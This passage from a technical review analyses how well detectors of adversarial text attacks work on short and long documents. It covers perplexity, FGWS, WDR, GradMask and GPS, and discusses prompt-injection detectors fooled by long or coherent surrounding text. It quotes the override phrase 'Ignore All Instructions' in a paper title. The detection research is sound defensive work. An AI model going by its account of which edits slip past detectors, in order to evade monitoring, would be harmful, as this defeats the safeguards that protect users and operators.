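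With the best possible settings, attention can do far better than averaging in very long texts. Barnfield and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of altered tokens, attention's error rate can fall to zero as L grows if θ stays above √(2 log L) by some constant factor, the same threshold as for the largest score in the previous section. With averaging, θ has to grow faster than √L for the error rate to fall to zero.

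The discriminator still has to learn those settings. Training in this model begins with equal attention to every token, so the first step can only learn from averages. One can measure what it learns by the cosine between the learned direction and the true signal, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Their formulas give

cosine = 1/√(1 + L/(α(πθR)²)),

where π is the share of training documents that are altered and α is the number of training documents divided by the number of dimensions in each vector. With π = 1/2, α = 1 and the same five edits, the cosine is 0.60 for 100 tokens and 0.23 for 1,000. Documents ten times as long need ten times as many training examples to reach the same match.

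A second training step can then direct attention to the altered tokens, or away from them with some settings. BERT has advantages here because it learns useful attention patterns from ordinary text before fine-tuning, and its many layers can compare a word with its neighbours before pooling. The figures show why long documents slow learning, but they don't predict how many examples BERT needs.

Kramár and colleagues' results suggest that the training documents matter as much as the design. An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 87.88% of the attacks in very long prompts. Including long prompts in the training cost 22 times as much but reduced the misses to 1.34% with the same design. The probe then flagged 1.17% of harmless long prompts, up from none, so a general increase in flagging long prompts explains little of the improvement.

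Ronchetti found something similar with a detector that requires no training. One part of it compares a language model's internal state at the last token with its states for labelled examples. For harmful content, the average AUC fell from 0.742 on short prompts to 0.554 on long ones when all the examples were short. It recovered to 0.722 when the detector compared long prompts with longer examples. Most of the drop therefore came from the difference in length between the examples and the prompts. A discriminator trained on 100-token reviews may fail on 1,000-token reviews because of this mismatch as well as dilution.

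### One label for a thousand tokens

The label on an altered training document shows that something was changed, but not which words. Five edits could occupy about 75 million different sets of positions in a 100-token review and about 8 trillion in a 1,000-token review. To classify reviews correctly, a discriminator must learn what altered words have in common, though it doesn't have to find the exact set of positions.

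Mean pooling makes this harder because it gives every token the same correction during training. After each error, training adjusts the network according to how a small change in each token's vector would have affected the result. Under mean pooling, that effect is 1/n of the effect of changing the pooled vector, whichever token changes. In the long review, the 995 unaltered tokens therefore receive the same correction as the five edited ones. Ordinary words also appear in clean texts, so their corrections largely cancel, but only over many documents. Attention gives some tokens larger corrections than others, but at first it may give the larger ones to the wrong tokens.

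Longer documents also contain more words that might correlate with the label by coincidence. If a few altered reviews in the training set happen to discuss parking, the discriminator may learn to treat mentions of parking as a sign of alteration. Labels for individual tokens would prevent this, and researchers who create the attacks can produce these labels by comparing each altered text with its original.

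### Other reviews differ more than the altered twin does

If a discriminator could compare a suspicious review with its original, length would hardly matter. The scores of the 995 shared tokens would cancel out, leaving only the five changed words and the words they replaced. Under the assumptions of the previous section, the altered version would have the higher total suspicion score in all but about one case in a million, whether the review had 100 tokens or 10,000.

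The discriminator receives only one version of a review, so it must compare that version with what it has learned from other people's reviews, which differ in topic, vocabulary and style. If average scores vary between reviews with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the previous section's example, a short review with five edits at m = 3 scores higher than a random clean one 77% of the time. For long reviews the figure is 54%, close to chance.

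Training can reduce this problem by finding features that vary little across topics and authors. But it only minimises errors on the training documents, where a difference in topic or style that happens to separate the two classes may be much easier to learn than the edits.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a particular dataset but is unrelated to the edits. TCAB, the Text Classification Attack Benchmark, best illustrates the risk. To build it, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran twelve attack methods against BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and XLNet. They used three collections for sentiment (tweets about climate change, IMDB film reviews, and the short movie-review phrases in SST-2) and three for abuse (Wikipedia discussion comments, tweets from Hatebase, and Civil Comments from news sites). Each attack could query the target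 model up to 500 times per text. TCAB contains all 1,504,607 attacks that changed the model's answer and 909,987 clean texts.

In the abuse collections, the researchers attacked only toxic comments, since few people want their harmless comments to look abusive. But the unaltered comments are a random sample, and only 9.6% of Wikipedia comments and 8% of Civil Comments are toxic. Toxicity alone therefore helps a classifier tell altered comments from unaltered ones.

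Human readers still found 81% of the altered comments toxic in both the Wikipedia and Civil Comments collections. By a rough calculation, a rule that flagged every comment these readers found toxic, without looking for edits, would have a balanced accuracy of about 86% on Wikipedia and 87% on Civil Comments. A fine-tuned BERT discriminator scored 88.2% and 87.1% on attacks against RoBERTa. The similarity in scores does not prove that the discriminator relied on toxicity. On Hatebase, where 83.2% of all tweets are toxic, the same rule would do no better than guessing, but the discriminator still reached 90.2%.

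Attack software can leave traces of its own. TCAB prints an example of a Wikipedia comment altered by an attack from the OpenAttack toolkit. The new version has a space before a comma and normal capitals in a word that the writer had typed as "YOu". Neither change looks like an attempt to fool the target, and both may come from the way the program splits and rejoins text. A discriminator could learn to flag such spacing, but that method would fail once an attacker tidied the output.

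Some detectors also respond to length itself. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) describes a test of prompt-injection detectors on passages from the middle of legal contracts. The researchers started with two tokens and lengthened the passages step by step. Most detectors flagged almost nothing at any length. A few flagged nearly every passage once it reached 16 to 24 tokens, and another's flag rate fell by 37.3 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. If altered and clean texts differ in length in the training data, a discriminator can learn that difference instead of the edits.

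### Why all versions of a text must stay together

Researchers test a discriminator on texts that they did not use to train it. Dividing adversarial texts at random is not enough to keep the two sets separate, because twelve attacks on three targets can produce up to 36 altered versions of one review, and a random division would put some in the training set and others in the test set. The discriminator could then label a test review as altered based on the film it discusses, because other versions of that review were labelled as altered in training.

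This leak is likely to be worst for long documents with few edits. Two altered versions of the 1,000-token review with five edits each share at least 990 tokens, so they are easy to match. A test with this leak could therefore make the discriminator look best on the documents where the edits are hardest to find. The leak can also lower the score if the training set contains only the clean original, because the discriminator may memorize that text as clean and label the altered version clean too.

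Asthana and colleagues avoided both problems by putting every version of a source text, including the original, into the same part of the data (60% for training and 20% each for validation and testing). This prevents the discriminator from recognising individual texts, but it doesn't remove shortcuts that apply to a whole class, such as toxicity. Pairing each altered text with its own original would remove these shortcuts too, because the two classes would have the same mix of topics and writers.

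### The TCAB results

Asthana and colleagues fine-tuned BERT as a discriminator and then tried adding three groups of hand-made features to its output:

- Text features describe the surface of the document, such as word lengths, punctuation, repeated spaces, unusual capitals and characters outside the basic English set.
- Language-model features measure how probable the words are in context, including the perplexity of the text.
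- Target-model features describe how the classifier under attack responds, including its output probabilities, its internal activations and how strongly each token influences it.

They calculated many of these features for the whole text and separately for its first quarter, middle half and last quarter. This gives the final classifier some information about where the oddities are, which would be lost in a single average. The table shows results for attacks on RoBERTa. The last column uses all three groups in an ensemble of decision trees.

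| Collection | Average length (words) | BERT alone (balanced accuracy, %) | BERT with features (balanced accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 14 | 90.2 | 93.3 |
| Climate change | 17 | 91.1 | 91.8 |
| SST-2 | 19 | 92.8 | 92.0 |
| Civil Comments | 51 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
| Wikipedia | 68 | 88.2 | 92.8 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.9 | 97.3 |

The features helped on every dataset except SST-2. The target-model features were especially useful, because an attack that only just changes the target's answer can leave signs of this in the target's internal state. The researchers also trained the same kinds of model to identify the attack method. Choosing among eleven methods and "clean", the best models were right about two-thirds of the time on average, compared with 8% for guessing, so the methods evidently leave distinctive traces.

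IMDB has by far the longest texts and the highest accuracy, the opposite of what we would expect from dilution. But its advantage is much smaller for the other two targets. BERT alone did better on the short SST-2 phrases than on IMDB reviews when the attacks targeted BERT (93.7% against 91.8%) or XLNet (92.5% against 90.3%). With features added, IMDB had the highest accuracy for both targets, but was only 0.1 or 0.2 points ahead of the next-best collection. Even so, these results do not suggest that the longer reviews were harder.

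### Why the film reviews were not harder

The most likely reason is that many of the IMDB attacks were not subtle. TCAB classifies VIPER, DeepWordBug, HotFlip and two versions of TextBugger as attacks that alter characters. Together they account for about 109,000 of the 152,000 successful IMDB attacks, or 71%, compared with between 46% and 53% in the other five collections. VIPER alone supplied a quarter of the IMDB attacks, and a program can easily spot its look-alike letters by checking for unusual characters.

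The IMDB attacks probably also changed more words. Four of the twelve methods came from the OpenAttack toolkit, and these changed a larger share of words than any of the other eight. They produced 63% of the successful attacks on IMDB but at most 42% on any other collection. So the IMDB reviews are a poor example of long documents with few edits.

Including only successful attacks contributed to this imbalance. VIPER succeeded on 88% of its IMDB attempts. The four methods that limit how many words they may change succeeded on 11% to 46%, and their failures are not in the dataset. A few careful substitutions may often fail on a long review, in which case the remaining attacks will tend to be heavy-handed. Human readers agreed with the original sentiment label for only 52.4% of the altered IMDB reviews in a sample, and for 35% of those altered by VIPER.

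Truncation may also have helped. The IMDB target models process only the first 128 tokens of each review, while the average review has 231 words, so any edit that helped change the answer must be in those tokens. An attack that ranks words by their influence on the target gains nothing by editing the rest. Its edits are therefore closer together than the length of the review suggests, and the separate features for the first quarter of the text could capture them.

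Character edits don't explain the whole pattern. Among the other five collections, accuracy does not rise with the share of character edits. Wikipedia has the largest share of the five (53%), but BERT alone did worse there than on Hatebase, climate tweets or SST-2. Asthana and colleagues report detection accuracy by collection and target model. Breaking it down by attack method and text length as well would show whether long reviews with a few word substitutions were also easy to detect.

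### Hidden instructions in short and long texts

The best controlled evidence about length comes from 2026 studies of prompt injection, because researchers can easily keep the injected instruction the same and change the text around it. Unlike five scattered synonyms, though, an injected instruction is usually one continuous passage with its own purpose. Interest in such tests is recent, and most earlier benchmarks used inputs of only tens to a few hundred tokens, according to *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026).

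In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three published detectors with instructions that contained no harmful wording but told the model to change its behaviour. ProtectAI-v2, a fine-tuned relative of BERT, gave these instructions an average attack probability of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside ordinary documents. For instructions with harmful wording, the average fell from 0.226 to 0.086.

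Biswas tested whether dilution explains these drops by surrounding the instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral padding. At 600 characters, the average score was 0.007 in the coherent text and 0.600 in the padding. Length alone cannot be the cause, because both inputs were the same length and far too short for truncation to matter. The detector seems to treat coherent text as evidence that the input is harmless, which can outweigh the evidence from the instruction.

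This effect is stronger than the one in the statistical model, where unaltered tokens add only noise. It may also apply to adversarial edits, since a long, well-written review contains plenty of evidence that it is ordinary. However, the effect varies between detectors. The larger of Meta's two versions of Prompt-Guard-2 scored the harmlessly worded instructions 0.001 alone and 0.005 in a document, so the surrounding text had almost no signal to weaken.

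In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) built LC-Inj-SQuAD, a test with long documents. They started with short passages that each answered a question and also contained an injected instruction. A language model then expanded the text before and after the answer, producing 694 matched pairs. The long versions average 4,032 words, compared with 100 to 300 for the short passages in earlier work.

The paper is mainly about MINE, a filter that keeps the passages most relevant to the user's question, but the comparison also includes a supervised detector that finds and removes injected instructions. With this detector in place, none of the attacks succeeded at either length, across three language models and five styles of attack, even though the longer texts were more than ten times the length of the shorter ones. A detector that removed too much text would also stop every attack, so this result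 alone is weak evidence that the detector works well. For one style of attack, the language models answered at most 26% of the questions correctly after the detector had processed the text.

With an untrained filter that looks for passages unlike the rest, the share of successful attacks rose from 52% in the short texts to 81% in the long ones for one language model, and changed by less than four points for the other two. Phan and colleagues measure attack success by the language model's final answer and do not give true and false positive rates for either method. The matched pairs also differ in more than length, because a language model wrote most of the long version.

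### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to fix the number of word substitutions, vary the document's length and measure how well a discriminator does. The closest is a prompt-injection test in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which placed attack text in the middle of emails cut to seven lengths, from 20 to 2,000 words, with 500 clean and 500 attacked documents at each length. The AUC fell only from 1.000 to 0.998, but at a fixed threshold the detector flagged every clean document of 2,000 words. The detector also scores short windows of text instead of the whole document, and the inserted text is again a continuous passage.

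Research on attacks gives some reason to think that a fixed number of edits, regardless of document length, is realistic. *TextBugger* (2018) describes attacks on three commercial text classifiers, using documents of up to 200 words. The total length of the altered sentences rose with document length up to about 60 words and then hardly changed. The researchers did not test whether longer documents were harder for a discriminator to classify.

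In the missing experiment, adding clean text to an altered review could change the target classifier's answer back to the correct one, so the review would no longer be an adversarial example. Keeping only the reviews that still fool the target would favour those with especially effective edits, which may also be more conspicuous. Researchers could avoid this bias by keeping every review at every length and reporting separately which ones still fool the target.

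## Features taken from the words themselves

Some detectors compute a fixed measure of how odd the wording is instead of learning one from labelled documents. They may check how common the words are, how predictable they are in context, or whether they are spelled correctly.

### Perplexity

A language model such as GPT-2 gives each token a probability p_i, based on the tokens before it. The token's surprise is −log p_i, which is close to 0 for an expected token and 6.9 for one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over all n tokens:

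perplexity = exp(−(log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_n)/n)

The detector flags a text if its perplexity is above a threshold.

Suppose the tokens of an ordinary restaurant review have an average surprise of 3, which gives a perplexity of 20.1. An attacker replaces five of them with words that each have a surprise of 9, or a probability of about 1 in 8,100. This adds 30 to the total surprise, whatever the length of the review. In a 100-token review, the average rises from 3 to 3.3 and the perplexity from 20.1 to 27.1. In a 1,000-token review, the average rises only to 3.03 and the perplexity to 20.7. Five unusual dish names would have the same effect.

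If individual tokens' surprise has a standard deviation of 2, this is the earlier example with m = 3, in which averaging caught 44% of attacks on the short review and 12% on the long one.

Averaging works much better when the whole text is suspect. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (Hao and Fauss, 2024) used perplexity to tell ChatGPT's essays from those of human test-takers. Perplexity separated essays of 400 to 600 words almost perfectly but did worse on single sentences, and telling the two apart was generally difficult below about 100 words. Each token of a machine-written essay adds a little evidence, so the total grows with length, whereas five edits provide no more evidence in a long document than in a short one.

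### Misspellings, names and jargon

Character edits usually leave stronger traces than word substitutions. Asthana and colleagues show three attacks on the sentence "the acting is amateurish", each of which changed the target's answer from negative to positive. Two misspelled the last word, as "amateirish" and "aateurish", and a spelling checker would catch both. The third replaced it with "enthusiastic", a correctly spelled word that fits the sentence but reverses its meaning.

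Misspellings also tend to raise perplexity more, because a misspelled word may be split into pieces, each of which can be surprising. Even changing capitals can alter the split and so the probabilities, as *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) notes in tests on AI-written text. Word-level attacks can avoid this rise in perplexity by choosing fluent replacements, and one of them, Genetic, screens its candidates with a language model.

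In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton proposed placing a word-recognition model in front of the target classifier. They trained it to recognise words despite added, missing or swapped letters or keyboard mistakes. Such a model can correct a typo whether or not an attacker made it, but a detector has to tell deliberate typos from accidental ones.

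Suppose a spelling checker finds every misspelling, an attacker misspells five words, and ordinary reviewers misspell one word in 200 at random. Clean reviews then average 0.5 misspellings if they are 100 words long and five if they are 1,000 words long. To flag at most 5% of clean reviews, a detector can flag the short ones with three or more misspellings, which catches every attack. For the long ones it has to require ten, and only 56% of attacked reviews have that many. A detector can therefore miss attacks in long reviews even when it finds every misspelling. Length matters much less when the attacker uses look-alike letters from another alphabet, because these hardly ever occur in ordinary English reviews.

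Names and technical terms cause similar trouble for detectors that look for unlikely words. Zhu and colleagues report that the least natural tokens in clean sentences are typically proper nouns, rare entities or connecting words. A long news article may contain dozens of such tokens.

### Word frequency and FGWS

Synonym attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, measured this by counting how often each word occurred in the target model's training data. When PWWS attacked IMDB reviews, the average natural logarithm of the count was 6.9 for the original words and 4.4 for their replacements, which correspond to roughly 1,000 and 80 occurrences.

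The difference is large, but ordinary words also vary widely in frequency. In an earlier version of the paper, with BERT as the target, the words that PWWS could have replaced in IMDB reviews had an average log frequency of 6.5, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The replacements averaged 4.6, so m is only about 1 when rarity is the suspicion score. Five such edits would shift the average of 1,000 scores by 0.16 of that average's standard deviation.

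The detector that Mozes and colleagues built, FGWS, gets more out of rare words by testing whether they affect the target's answer:

1. It selects every word whose log frequency in the target's training data is below a threshold, δ.
2. For each selected word, it collects synonyms from WordNet and nearby words from GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words with similar uses are close together.
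3. It picks the most frequent candidate and makes the replacement if that candidate is more common than the original word.
4. It submits the new text to the target classifier and measures how far the probability of the original answer has fallen. If the fall exceeds a second threshold, γ, it flags the text.

Mozes and colleagues chose δ by testing the detector on a simple synonym attack, and set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of clean validation texts. FGWS uses the target model's predictions as well as the wording, so it is not purely text-based.

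In one example, the target model gave "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" a near-certain probability of being positive. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", which raised the probability of the negative label to 56.3%. FGWS happened to restore both original words, which returned the positive label to 99.9% and lowered the probability of the negative label by about 56 percentage points.

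The second query prevents some false alarms. In a clean review, FGWS replaced "cheesey" with "cheesy" and "plotless" with "unwatchable", but the target's confidence that the review was negative stayed at 99.9%. A perplexity detector has no such check, so it counts every oddity, whether or not it affects the target's prediction.

However, FGWS's replacements can change the meaning of a clean text. In a fan's review of a concert DVD, FGWS changed "wholeheartedly" to "disagree", "munich" to "germany" and "tumble driers" to "fall dryer". The target's answer changed from 99.4% positive to 50.1% negative, which caused a false alarm. FGWS can also miss attacks that use fairly common words. One attack reversed the target's answer on a horror-film review of about 85 words by changing only "old" to "ancient". "Ancient" was too common for FGWS to select, so the detector changed nothing.

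### Results on the RTD-Guard benchmark

In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) released a collection of attacked texts that can be used to compare perplexity and FGWS. Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard, their detector based on finding replaced words, on part of this collection. They used the AG News, IMDB and Yelp datasets, with a BERT classifier as the target for each.

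The four attacks are TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj, a version of TextFooler that requires replacements to be much closer in meaning to the original. Zhu and colleagues left out character-level attacks because spell checkers often catch them. The perplexity scores come from GPT-2.

The table gives the AUC for each combination.

| Texts (median words) | Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
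|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (44) | Perplexity | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| Yelp (152) | Perplexity | 0.768 | 0.748 | 0.665 | 0.627 |
| IMDB (161) | Perplexity | 0.751 | 0.695 | 0.650 | 0.685 |
| AG News (44) | FGWS | 0.842 | 0.910 | 0.716 | 0.729 |
| Yelp (152) | FGWS | 0.876 | 0.910 | 0.703 | 0.823 |
| IMDB (161) | FGWS | 0.873 | 0.908 | 0.709 | 0.784 |

Perplexity detects TextFooler and PWWS attacks much better in short news items than in long reviews. At a threshold that flags 10% of clean texts, it catches 69.5% of TextFooler attacks on AG News but only 43.9% on IMDB and 39.8% on Yelp.

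FGWS shows no such decline. It does not divide its score by the number of words, so extra text does not automatically weaken the signal. The target's answer may also be more stable on a long review when FGWS replaces harmless rare words. In Mozes and colleagues' tests, running clean texts through FGWS lowered a RoBERTa target's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on IMDB and by 1.8 on the short sentences of SST-2.

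FGWS's performance depends more on the kind of attack than on document length. Against BAE, its AUC is about 0.71 on all three datasets, probably because BAE uses rare words as replacements less often. Even so, FGWS catches 62–65% of BAE attacks at the 10% threshold, compared with 18–24% for perplexity.

### How far dilution explains the perplexity results

Dilution could explain why perplexity was less effective on longer texts against TextFooler and PWWS, but the datasets also differ in genre. AG News consists of edited news items, while IMDB and Yelp contain reviews by members of the public, whose spelling and style probably vary more. That variation would make altered reviews harder to detect at any length.

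In the original TextFooler experiments, the attack also changed a larger share of the words in AG News items than in Yelp or IMDB reviews. If those rates roughly hold for this benchmark, the news items were easier to flag partly because the attack changed more of each one. But Yelp's rate is more than twice IMDB's for reviews of similar length, and perplexity does only slightly better on Yelp, so the edit rate isn't the whole explanation either.

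Yoo and colleagues tested perplexity on SST-2, whose sentences have a median of 16 words. Against TextFooler, its AUC was 0.731 on SST-2, 0.769 on IMDB and 0.910 on AG News. Detection was worst on the shortest texts, so greater length is not the only thing that makes it hard. An average over 16 words varies a lot by chance, and an attack on a short sentence may need only two or three edits.

For BAE, the table shows almost no difference between short and long texts, possibly because BAE's fluent replacements are barely more surprising than the original words and so leave little signal for a long text to dilute. This evidence is shaky, however. Yoo and colleagues measured 0.730 for perplexity against BAE on AG News, while Zhu and colleagues measured 0.663 with the same benchmark and language model. The AG News attacks are also an unusual sample, because BAE fooled BERT on only 14% of the news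 items, compared with 64% of the IMDB reviews.

A smaller experiment by Yoo and colleagues may come closer to holding the number of edits constant. They tested perplexity on a typing-error attack designed by Pruthi and colleagues. By default, this attack changes at most one word per text in TextAttack, the software library Yoo and colleagues used for their main attacks, but they do not say whether they kept that default. On AG News, the AUC was 0.713 with either BERT or RoBERTa as the target. On IMDB, it was 0.550 with BERT and 0.640 with RoBERTa.

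These results are close to what dilution predicts. Assuming that each text contains one typo and that average surprise is normally distributed, perplexity's AUC should fall from 0.713 at 44 words to about 0.56 at 161 words if most of the ordinary variation comes from differences between documents, or to about 0.62 if it comes from individual words. The measured values lie just outside this range on either side. The texts also differ in genre, but this is still better evidence of dilution than the TextFooler results, where the number of edits probably varied widely.

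The typo results also show that a document can be hard to flag even when the edit in it is easy to recognise. On IMDB with a BERT target, perplexity worked less well against typos than against any of the four word-level attacks. A typo may be more surprising than a synonym, but one typo adds less to the document's total surprise than a dozen replaced words do.

### The objection that text alone is not enough

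Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2021), in *SEPP*, argue that recent attacks change so little that they "confuse all text-based methods". In their example, the PWWS attack changed two words in a review of the film *Caddyshack II*, "script" to "hand" and "ace" to "genius". This changed the target classifier's prediction from negative to positive, although both new words are common and correctly spelled.

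Nguyen-Son and colleagues' experiments with trained detectors give the objection some support. They tested several text-only detectors, including large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on IMDB reviews that PWWS had altered, and accuracy was between 80% and 95%. But PWWS uses the same substitutions repeatedly. Each substitution in a sample of held-out reviews also appeared in about 1,544 training texts on average. When the researchers prevented the attack from reusing substitutions, accuracy fell to between 50% and 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The detectors had apparently learned the replacements PWWS uses most often rather than a general way to recognise altered text.

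The second test also had far less training data, about 2,000 texts instead of 26,000 or more, which may explain part of the fall but probably not all of it. On AG News, the large language models reached between 89% and 94% with about 2,500 training texts when substitutions could recur. However, news items are much shorter than film reviews, so they may require fewer training examples.

The perplexity results contradict the claim that minimal edits defeat all text-based methods. GPT-2 was not trained on attacked texts, so it could not have memorised PWWS's replacements. Its perplexity scores still detected PWWS attacks with an AUC of 0.869 on AG News and 0.695 on IMDB. The wording therefore contains evidence of an attack, which trained detectors may fail to learn. FGWS does better on IMDB's long reviews, but it is not evidence against the claim because it queries the target model as well as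 using the text.

However, the objection is more convincing for minimal attacks, and many of the benchmark's attacks are not minimal. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.550 against typing errors in IMDB reviews, which is not much better than guessing. Perplexity can also miss extensive changes if the wording is fluent. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite whole messages until the rewrites fooled a target. At a threshold that flagged 1% of clean texts, perplexity missed 77% to 100% of the rewrites.

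## Features taken from the classifier under attack

An attacker chooses edits for their effect on the target classifier, so the target's behaviour can reveal edits that look ordinary. In the *Caddyshack II* review, "hand" and "genius" are common words, but the positive label depends on them. Masking them may turn the label back to negative, whereas masking two words in an unaltered review usually leaves its label unchanged. FGWS relies partly on this effect when it submits a second version of a text to the target. In TCAB, the features taken from the target were especially useful. Detectors based mainly on the target's behaviour do much better than perplexity on long reviews.

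### How an altered text reacts to missing words

*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a negative film review. An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the target then called the review positive. The table shows the target's margin when one word at a time is missing. The margin is the target's raw score for the label it gave the full text, minus its score for the other label. A negative margin means the label has changed.

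| Missing word | Margin, original review | Margin, altered review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing either substitute makes the classifier label the altered review negative again. In the original, even removing "worst" only halves the margin. The altered review is also more sensitive to the removal of words the attacker didn't change. Removing "absolutely" cuts its margin from 4.02 to 0.79 but hardly changes the original's.

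This general instability arises because most attacks stop as soon as the label flips, which leaves the text just past the boundary between two labels. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* describes a detector, MLMD, that masks each word in turn and has a language model fill the gap in three ways. The results imply that, in AG News items altered by TextFooler, about 54% of the words had at least one replacement that changed the target classifier's label. Replacements rarely changed the label of clean items.

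Altered texts are fragile enough that a defender can often repair them without knowing where the edits are. In *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) recovered the correct label for about 80% of adversarial texts by swapping in synonyms or translating the text into another language and back, and using a second classifier to help decide which label was right. Edits made for one classifier also often fail on another. Of the IMDB reviews that TextBugger altered to fool one of their two networks, only 20% to 31% fooled the other.

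Length dilutes this evidence less than it dilutes an average of word scores. Suppose the margin, M, is the sum of each word's contribution, and an attack has to remove it with five edits. Each edit must shift the margin by at least M/5 on average, whether the review has 100 tokens or 1,000. If all the original words contribute equally, each contributes M/100 in the short review and M/1,000 in the long one. On average, an edit is therefore at least 20 times as influential as an ordinary word in the short review and 200 times in the long one. Real classifiers don't simply add up word contributions, and the classification of a clean text may depend on a few strong words. But a successful attack has to move the target's output across the decision boundary however much unaltered text there is.

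### Testing every word with WDR

Mosca and colleagues turned this test into a detector called WDR, for word-level differential reaction. It replaces each word in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and calculates

WDR_i = z_c(x without word i) − max z_y(x without word i),

where z_y is the target's raw score for label y, c is the label it gave the full text, and the maximum covers all the other labels. WDR then sorts the values and passes the list to a small ensemble of decision trees, which learns from clean and altered examples. The first three values in the sorted list influence the trees most, so hundreds of ordinary words in a long review don't drown out a few edits.

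The researchers trained the trees on 3,000 IMDB reviews, half of them altered by PWWS. The target was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On other reviews from the same source, WDR caught 95.2% of the altered ones and flagged 10.5% of the clean ones. With a lower threshold it caught 98.4% and flagged 17.7%.

WDR did worse on short texts. On brief Rotten Tomatoes reviews, it still caught about 85% of PWWS attacks, but the reported averages imply that it flagged roughly 36% of clean reviews. Mosca and colleagues suggest that a short review may contain only a few words that matter to the prediction, so removing one can change the classifier's output for a clean review much as it does for an altered one. A long review usually has other evidence for the same label.

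False alarms also depend on how sure the target was of its original answer, because a clean text near the decision boundary is fragile too. By the same calculation, WDR flagged about 10% of clean AG News items in a test with PWWS but about 33% in a test with BAE, even though the target and collection were the same. The clean items probably differed, because the researchers paired each successful attack with its original. BAE seldom succeeds on AG News, and the items on which it does are likely to be ones the target was already unsure about.

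WDR's main drawback for long documents is its running time, since the target has to process the text once for every word. Zhu and colleagues timed several detectors on 2,444 AG News items. The target alone took 8.9 seconds and WDR took 384.1 seconds. That is 43 times as long, close to the items' median length of 44 words. A 1,000-word review would need about 1,000 runs, each on a longer input than a typical AG News item.

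A detector that tests every word can still dilute the signal from a few edits when it computes its score. MLMD tries three replacements per word and uses the fraction that change the target classifier's prediction as its score. If only replacements at the five edited words changed the prediction, the score would be at most 0.05 in a 100-word review and 0.005 in a 1,000-word one. WDR avoids this by sorting the classifier's word-by-word reactions.

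### Masking the words with the largest gradients

Testing only the words most likely to matter takes less computation. A word's gradient measures how much a small change in that word's vector would change the target's output. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the words. GradMask, which Han Cheol Moon and colleagues introduced in 2022, masks the words with the largest gradients and measures how far the target's confidence falls.

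In Zhu and colleagues' tests, GradMask usually worked best when it masked only one word, or two against TF-adj, even though most attacks change several. Masking more words made it perform worse, mainly because it began to flag clean texts.

The gradient shows which words support the target's current answer. These tend to be the attacker's words in an altered review, while in a clean review they are the words that express its opinion, such as "wonderful", "moving" and "superb". Masking one opinion word leaves the others to support the label, but masking five may remove most of the evidence that the review is positive, lowering the target's confidence just as it would for an altered text. Long clean reviews should be affected less because they contain more such words, although Zhu and colleagues don't test the effect of length separately.

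The tests of MLMD also suggest that masking words together makes detection less accurate. A version of MLMD that masked the most important 30% of words one at a time, without refilling the gaps, was 6.3 percentage points more accurate on average than GradMask. But masking words one at a time requires many more queries.

The gradient can also miss some of the edits because the attacker ranked the words by their importance to the original label, while the defender has only the altered text and its new label. A word that mattered to the original label may not matter to the new one.

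### Measuring how far the representation moves with GPS

GPS, the detector by Tuck and Verma, also starts from gradients but masks words individually. It ranks all the words and takes the top 20. Then it masks each of these in turn and measures how far the target's internal representation of the text moves:

s_k = 1 − (e · e_k)/(‖e‖ ‖e_k‖).

Here e is the average of the final-layer vectors for the full text, and e_k is the same average with word k masked. The score s_k is 0 if masking the word leaves the direction of the average unchanged, and it grows as the direction changes more. A small neural network then takes the importance and sensitivity scores in word order, with zeros for all words outside the top 20, and classifies the text as adversarial or not. This network needs labelled examples of altered texts.

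In one example, an attack replaced "awful" with "terrible" in "The film was severely awful." Masking "awful" in the original gave a sensitivity of 0.014, and masking "terrible" in the altered sentence gave 0.028. These values match the averages for clean and altered texts across all 18 combinations of dataset, attack and target. Masking 20 random words produced nearly the same ratio of altered to clean sensitivity, which suggests that altered texts are unstable throughout. Choosing words by gradient still makes the final decision more accurate. In the hardest combination, it raised accuracy from 0.606 to 0.755.

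The table shows GPS's accuracy on test sets that were half clean and half altered. DeBERTa is a newer relative of BERT.

| Texts | Target | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | RoBERTa | 0.887 | 0.845 | 0.895 |
| AG News | DeBERTa | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.897 |
| Yelp | RoBERTa | 0.899 | 0.836 | 0.927 |
| Yelp | DeBERTa | 0.917 | 0.870 | 0.931 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 0.919 | 0.845 | 0.958 |
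| IMDB | DeBERTa | 0.859 | 0.755 | 0.968 |

The highest and lowest figures both come from IMDB, so the kind of attack matters more here than document length. Tuck and Verma summarize the accuracy as over 85%, which holds for TextFooler and DeepWordBug, but five of the six BERT-Attack results are lower.

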